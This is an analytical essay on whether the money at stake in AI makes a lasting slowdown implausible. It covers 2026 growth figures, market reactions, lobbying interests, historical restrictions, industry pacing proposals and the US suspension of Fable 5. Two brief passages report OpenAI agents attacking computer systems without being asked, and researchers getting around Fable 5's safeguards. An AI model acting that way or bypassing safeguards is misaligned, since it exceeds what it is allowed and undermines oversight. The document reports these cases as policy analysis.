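The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter. The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent, and the upward revision partly reflected stronger investment in AI and software (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). In the first estimate, business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 percent and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4 percent (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy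 grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

Economists disagree about how much of this growth to credit to AI. The consultancy Oxford Economics estimated about a third, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That would be about 60 percent of the second quarter's growth, 38 percent of the third quarter's as first reported, and 30 percent of the revised figure. The choice of quarter could explain much of the range in the published shares.

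The treatment of imports makes an even bigger difference. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. If an American company buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million for investment and subtract $1 million for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to American GDP. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. On that calculation, AI's direct contribution was close to zero, but Chinn's investment figure leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs Americans.

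AI has also raised stock prices, and households that own stocks spend more when they feel richer, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by PYMNTS. Investment figures don't include this extra spending. Counting it makes AI's share of growth larger, but the spending depends on stock prices staying high.

These figures don't show how much growth would fall in a slowdown, because some of the builders and materials would be used for other work. The JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli told the Wall Street Journal, "You can’t just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged." Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3 percent in the third quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blames data centers for crowding out home building, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. If Rainey is right, a slowdown would help some home builders. Elected officials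 may still pay more attention to the headline growth rate than to these offsets.

### The sell-off of November 5

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Two days later, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent. *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost* (Rahman, 2026) links the fall to fears that Democrats would examine AI companies more closely and delay data centers.

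Voters had given investors a reason to worry. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout* (Mollman, 2026) reports that ten states held votes on 41 ballot measures about data centers, and that in all but one, voters supported some form of restriction or ban. The next governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on an immediate moratorium on new data centers. Chip stocks fell especially hard, with Nvidia losing 9 percent and Advanced Micro Devices 17 percent, according to the Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

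The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, because shares rose on Wednesday, when the election results were already known. It was the best rally after a midterm election in 44 years (Gioino 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) suggests that investors were at first relieved to have a clear result and took another day to think about what it meant for AI. That is plausible, but people could come up with a similar explanation after any fall in share prices.

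Technology shares had dropped sharply for other reasons that year. In July the seven largest technology companies lost $787 billion in a day, which *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* (Revell, 2026) attributes to their spending and the war with Iran. In late October, before the election, worries about AI spending helped to wipe $1 trillion from the Nasdaq 100. *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that reports on the November fall also mentioned doubts about the high prices of AI shares and did not establish the election as the only cause.

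If investors believed that a lasting slowdown would halve the value of the companies in the Nasdaq, a rise of 11 percentage points in the perceived chance of one would explain the whole 5.5 percent fall. The real change in expectations was presumably smaller, since other worries probably account for part of the fall. Investors were also reacting mainly to the threat to data centers, which voters opposed because of electricity bills, water use and the environment. Investors had much less reason to expect limits on models' capabilities.

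Two weeks later, investors were still eager to buy into a frontier AI company. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its proposed range, valuing the company at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares closed 17 percent higher on the first day, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Buyers at that price can't have thought a lasting slowdown was very likely.

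### Who would resist

The AI companies have the clearest reason to lobby, and they can easily afford it. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a campaign fund for candidates who favor light regulation, said it had raised $125 million that year. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

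These sums are tiny compared with what the industry could lose. If a rule would cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by a tenth, then lowering the chance of that rule by one percentage point is worth $1.5 billion to its shareholders. The industry could spend many times more than it does, but it is unclear whether more money would help. Mollman reports that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose their seats in November than those who opposed them. In terms of the earlier lobbying model, the industry has a huge prize to defend but may not be able to change its chances much.

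The industry does not lobby as a single group either. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also says the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that Anthropic would accept a slowdown. But legislators can quote it to any AI company that denies the dangers exist.

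Ordinary shareholders will find it hard to make Anthropic fight a slowdown. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust, whose members are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors, and the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders who dislike the result can sell, which would lower the share price and make it more expensive to raise money.

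Lenders have less to gain from AI than shareholders and can lose nearly as much. In November, Apollo and Goldman Sachs arranged about $44 billion of notes to pay for Nvidia chips for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Another company bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It has about $35 billion of debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and the chip company Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom might have to cover most of the loss, so it has a reason to oppose a slowdown even though it sells no AI model.

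Some of the risk falls on suppliers instead. Anthropic rents data center capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. In a slowdown, Anthropic could cancel, and SpaceX would have to find another tenant. Data center owners may therefore resist a slowdown more strongly than the AI companies that rent from them.

Savers are far more numerous, but each has less at stake. Their pension and index funds hold shares in the big technology companies because those companies make up much of the market. Someone with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund lost about $4,400 on November 5. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its IPO shares for individual investors, so more households now own part of a frontier AI company directly. Most savers will never campaign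 about AI policy, but politicians watch the market on their behalf. On the evening of the sell-off, President Trump blamed it on the people who had voted for Democrats.

Data centers paid close to half of all property taxes in 2025 in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of them. If new construction stopped, such a county would keep much of that revenue and mainly lose future growth. Places still waiting for their first data center would lose revenue they have been promised but don't yet collect. Many of their residents, who would live beside the data center, have voted against it.

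Business customers' reactions would depend on the kind of slowdown. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the previous year, and about 250 had each brought at least $10 million. If a government withdrew the models they use, these companies would have as much reason to complain as Americans did when saccharin was nearly banned, and they would have far better lobbyists. A rule that only stopped the training of new models would take away nothing they already have. Some might not mind at all, since Slok said earlier that AI costs were squeezing profits at some American companies and that he saw no effect on productivity yet.

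### Comparison with earlier cases

Dividing each sum by GDP puts the earlier cases on the same scale as AI. The figures below are rough, and all use American GDP (about $32 trillion in 2026) except the one for EU maize.

| Case | What the figure measures | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, 2026 | Capital spending by five companies | 2.6% |
| Prescription drugs, 2023 | Retail sales of about $450 billion | 1.6% |
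| Frontier AI, 2026 | Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.4% |
| Recorded music, 1999 | Sales | 0.15% |
| Libra, 2019 | Highest forecast of yearly revenue | 0.09% |
| Nuclear power | Estimated yearly saving over coal | 0.06% |
| GM maize in the EU | Estimated yearly gain to farmers | 0.001% |

The two AI figures are somewhat too high as shares of the American economy, because the companies earn and spend part of the money abroad. Even so, revenue from frontier AI is several times as large a share of the economy as the money at stake over Libra, nuclear power or GM maize. The figure for nuclear power would be larger if it counted all the electricity reactors sell instead of the saving over coal.

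Medicines are the only earlier restricted technology on a similar financial scale. As a share of GDP, Americans spend about four times as much on prescription drugs as OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and the requirement to prove that a drug works has survived. But drug companies plan their spending around that requirement, whereas technology companies planned the data centers now under construction assuming there would be no such rule.

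Capital spending on AI has no counterpart among the restricted technologies, and the closest comparison is the technology boom of the late 1990s. A Federal Reserve note described by EconoTimes found that investment in equipment and intellectual property, as a share of American GDP, was about 0.8 percentage points higher in early 2026 than in 2024 and slightly below its 2000 peak. In the 1990s, telecommunications companies laid a great deal of optical fiber that went unused for years, and their investors lost heavily after 2000 even though no government had restricted the internet. If AI companies disappoint their investors in the same way, much of the money that now gives people a reason to resist a slowdown will be gone before any restriction arrives.

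## Whether the money makes a lasting AI slowdown implausible

Money makes a decade-long halt to frontier AI unlikely, but it is a much weaker obstacle to slower development, or to a rule requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model. The head of Anthropic now supports limiting the speed of AI development and letting the government block releases. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a commercial model away from all its users in a day, although it let the model return less than three weeks later.

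### The argument and its best version

People who think money rules out a lasting slowdown rely on three premises:

- AI will be worth a vast amount, and companies and governments will be able to collect much of it.
- Value on that scale has worn down past restrictions.
- No opposing force is strong enough to keep a restriction in place.

Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives the most careful version of this argument, which doesn't require AI to do every job. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the economy's tasks at almost no cost, and workers move to the remaining tenth, so that each of those tasks gets ten times as much labor. In the paper's model, a task that gets too little effort holds back all the others. On one plausible assumption about how strong this effect is, output rises a hundredfold. The extra labor raises output tenfold, and it rises tenfold again because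 the automated tasks no longer hold anything back. This result requires AI to supply almost unlimited effort. If it supplied only nine times as much effort as people do now, output could rise about tenfold at most.

The makers of AI would collect only part of such a gain, but even a small part would be worth fighting for. If AI merely doubled American output, now about $32 trillion a year, and its makers kept 2.2 percent of the gain, the share Nordhaus estimated for innovators in general, they would receive about $700 billion a year. That is more than five times the current combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic.

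Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt that governments could enforce a restriction for long. They accept that rules on the largest training runs could work for some time, because such runs need so many chips. But programmers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. The requirement might eventually fall much further, since the human brain learns with the energy and data available to one person. Governments would therefore need ever closer surveillance to keep a restriction effective.

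For these reasons, they expect AI regulation to be less like nuclear power regulation than like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, takes a more favorable view of arms control. About ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, and he counts only the United States and France as having developed them independently. A restriction on AI that worked as well would slow it substantially.

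### England's textile machinery

Erdil and Besiroglu's main historical example is England's controls on textile machinery and skilled workers, which the government repealed in the 1840s after decades of smuggling.

England let its own mills use and improve the machines and tried only to stop them from spreading abroad, so the example is most relevant to keeping finished AI models inside one country. That may be even harder. A smuggler had to hide a machine or a skilled worker on a ship, whereas the weights of a leading open model (the numbers that training produces) take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

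The example is much less relevant to a limit on training. England never tried to stop people from inventing better machines, and 100,000 chips are harder to hide on a ship than a set of blueprints is.

Erdil and Besiroglu also limited their doubt to whether regulation could block explosive growth for several decades. A 15-year slowdown would not contradict them, and it would be a major success for people who want more time to make AI safe.

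### What companies could keep under a limit on training

A restriction need not take away all of AI's value. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a plan in which governments would prohibit training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power. They would also move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that could make smaller training runs dangerous. Companies could keep selling their existing models, which he thinks would make the plan more politically acceptable.

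A restriction can preserve the income from existing models only if governments act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or help build one that could. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so governments would then have to monitor even small groups of chips. If countries did not trust each other's monitoring, they might have to switch off their chips, and the income from existing models would disappear. The commercial cost of a restriction therefore depends partly on how long governments wait.

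Barnett lists 15 developments that could make AI harder to restrain. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, and all five are technical developments, such as better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. Society's dependence on AI is not among the five, and neither is AI companies' influence, which he calls reversible. On this analysis, money alone would not permanently prevent governments from restraining AI.

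But Barnett also thinks dependence and company influence worsen each other. A company may be much harder to resist once its customers cannot work without its product, so the "reversible" rating may apply only while dependence is limited. Money also pays for much of the research that leads to the irreversible developments.

Better algorithms may threaten a long restriction more than lobbying does. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about two chips in ten years. At the faster rate, the same drop would take less than three years. Heninger expects algorithms to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because researchers and investors would leave for other industries. Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict some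 AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months.

### Industries that regulation stalled

Heninger disputes the premise that great value weakens restrictions over time. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 56 percent of American electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s. He blames regulation for making new American plants uneconomical. He also thinks it held back research worldwide, noting that countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970.

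A common objection is that research would simply move to a country with looser rules. Heninger replies that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, which took a long time to develop and are hard to replace. Russia and China approved Covid-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective, which he attributes to the West's better medical research. He admits that AI research is easier to do remotely, but at several stages of the chip supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work.

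Heninger also questions how much AI's future value will influence governments. Officials have only other people's word that AI will make their country far richer, and promoters of other technologies have made similar promises. This point was stronger when he wrote the essay in 2023 than it is now that AI companies have tens of billions of dollars in revenue. But most of the value in Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is still a forecast.

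The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness, because an AI developer, unlike a utility, has no substitute for its main product. Heninger's examples show that regulation can stall an industry for decades, but they don't show that it could do so when companies have this much to lose.

Even Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote a piece saying that AI's future was already determined, once thought a long pause was possible. Heninger reports that Barnett argued regulation under existing institutions might stop AI research for 50 years, but that a 1,000-year pause would require something more drastic.

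### Developers who want a slower pace

Some of the pressure for a slowdown now comes from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons included that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

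Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

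In a second essay on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. None of these is that investors or customers would prevent a pause. But he runs a company with about $900 billion in commitments, so this omission is only weak evidence that money doesn't matter.

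The second essay also proposes a legal speed limit. A company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will voluntarily adopt a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The proposed law would restrict a company's research rather than its sales, so it would cost the company less than a ban on release.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) welcomed the waiting period but thought it was much too short. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which uses a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of such rules. The median estimates are below.

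| Waiting period | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain and assume the rule applies throughout a period of rapid progress. Anthropic also plans to delay one large training run by six weeks. Lifland's group estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research would continue, though the group suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

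Lifland argues that making AI safe will require many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing their lead. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If one or two years are enough, the United States can slow down alone and stay ahead.

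Amodei's essays show that a company with a lot to lose may still ask for regulation, which counts against the premise that no opposing force is strong enough. But the slowdown he has specified most clearly would last only months. Competition may limit what a company is willing to propose. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to set a good example also makes its rivals race faster.

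OpenAI's leaders also seem to worry about pressure from investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in September that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it was still exposed to that pressure.

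### Whether a slowdown would help the leading companies

Critics suspect that the leading companies want a slowdown for their own benefit. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development.

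The suspicion is reasonable. If all the leaders slowed down together, each could spend less on new models and earn money from its existing ones for longer, while customers would wait longer for better products. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage". But he also opposes using a federal law to stop states from passing stricter ones, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with regulations. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to take either position.

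If the subscribers are right about the companies' motives, the companies would profit from a mild slowdown that applied to all of them, so the argument that money makes a slowdown impossible needs revising. The companies would still lose money from a halt that left their new data centers underused.

The suit may also make a voluntary slowdown harder to arrange. Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Companies would face much less legal risk if a law required them to slow down than if they agreed among themselves to do so.

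### The restrictions on Fable 5

American policy has become more cautious as AI has become more valuable. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day in office in January 2025. His administration's plan that July described a race for "global dominance", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. But on June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls this "a full circle". AI companies' revenue had grown several times over in the meantime.

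The government soon went beyond voluntary measures. On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented. Anthropic could not check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

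Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws, but it still trained a new filter. The filter blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejected harmless requests more often (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

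On June 26 the government let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, after 18 days, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future models. He also said the department could restore the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

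A lot of money was at stake and the restriction ended quickly, but the money may have influenced Anthropic more than the government. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have worried about buying into a business that officials could shut down again, as Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. That gave Anthropic a strong reason to accept the government's terms.

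The episode is weak evidence of how long a restriction could last, because the government had objected to a specific problem and Anthropic fixed it. It is better evidence that commercial value does not stop governments from acting. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, yet officials forced it offline within days of its release. Most of those people could switch to an older model or a competitor's, so they had less reason to protest. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners that month.

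### The accord, the bills and the data centers

On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no legal requirements. The agreed measures also don't limit how fast a company may develop new models, so the accord is not evidence that the industry will accept a slowdown.

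Congress is considering stronger measures. By early December, its members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

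Voters have gone further than Congress by supporting local restrictions on data centers, which would make it harder to run existing models as well as train new ones. Amodei believes this opposition is "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If he is right, companies can't end the opposition by paying for power lines or promising lower electricity bills, and it may grow into opposition to AI itself. But if residents mainly care about bills, water and noise, companies can offer better terms or build elsewhere. Local bans will not cause much of a slowdown unless so many places adopt them that companies run out of good sites.

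### A halt, a speed limit and approval before release

A *halt* would stop companies from training more capable models. Most of the resistance would come from data center investors, since customers could keep using their current models. Governments would also have to restrict research and persuade other countries to do the same. Amodei, the developer who has argued most publicly for slowing down, opposes a pause.

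A halt that lasts a decade is therefore unlikely under present conditions, though money is only one reason. Better algorithms and rivalry with China would threaten it even if AI companies had no influence. A disaster that frightened the public, or a collapse in AI investment, could make a halt more likely.

A *speed limit* would let development continue at a slower rate, and there is a theoretical argument that it could last. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns about a technology's dangers both by expanding it and by waiting, but cannot reverse an expansion. The company may gain more than society does if the technology turns out well, or suffer less if it turns out badly. A regulator limits the technology's level in each period and adjusts later limits as new information arrives.

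Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know exactly what the company wants or how it learns. Of the rules with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A regulator might abandon a fixed limit, for example, if good news about safety made it look too strict. But the regulator in their model cares only about society's welfare, faces no lobbying or foreign competitors, and can enforce the limit perfectly. The proof therefore shows that a good speed limit need not become bad policy over time, but not that it would survive political pressure.

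Companies have less reason to fight a speed limit than a halt, especially if the limit binds their rivals too. Suppose a speed limit made Anthropic's revenue take two years to grow 2.4-fold instead of one. Its revenue would still rise by about 55 percent in the first year, just enough to cover its average yearly computing payments from late 2027. A weak limit, such as a 90-day waiting period, could probably stay in force for many years despite the money at stake. But the limits that companies find easiest to accept are likely to delay AI the least. A limit that added ten years to AI's development would threaten the same investments as a halt.

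Approval before release is most likely to last. Americans have kept the requirement that drug companies prove their medicines work, and AI approval would likewise let a company sell its product once it passes. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

Requiring approval before sale might not slow development much, however, because a company could train a powerful model and use it internally to build the next one while waiting for permission. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases. Lifland agrees, although he expects disputes about which models are too dangerous.

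Those disputes would be hard to settle because regulators have no equivalent of a clinical trial for AI safety. Developers don't even have an agreed way to measure how serious it is when someone gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic warned in June that applying the standard the government had used for Fable 5 to every company would essentially halt all new releases. A lenient standard could let almost everything through. Companies that could not abolish an approval requirement would still have a strong reason to lobby for an easier test, which could greatly weaken the restriction without any change to the law.
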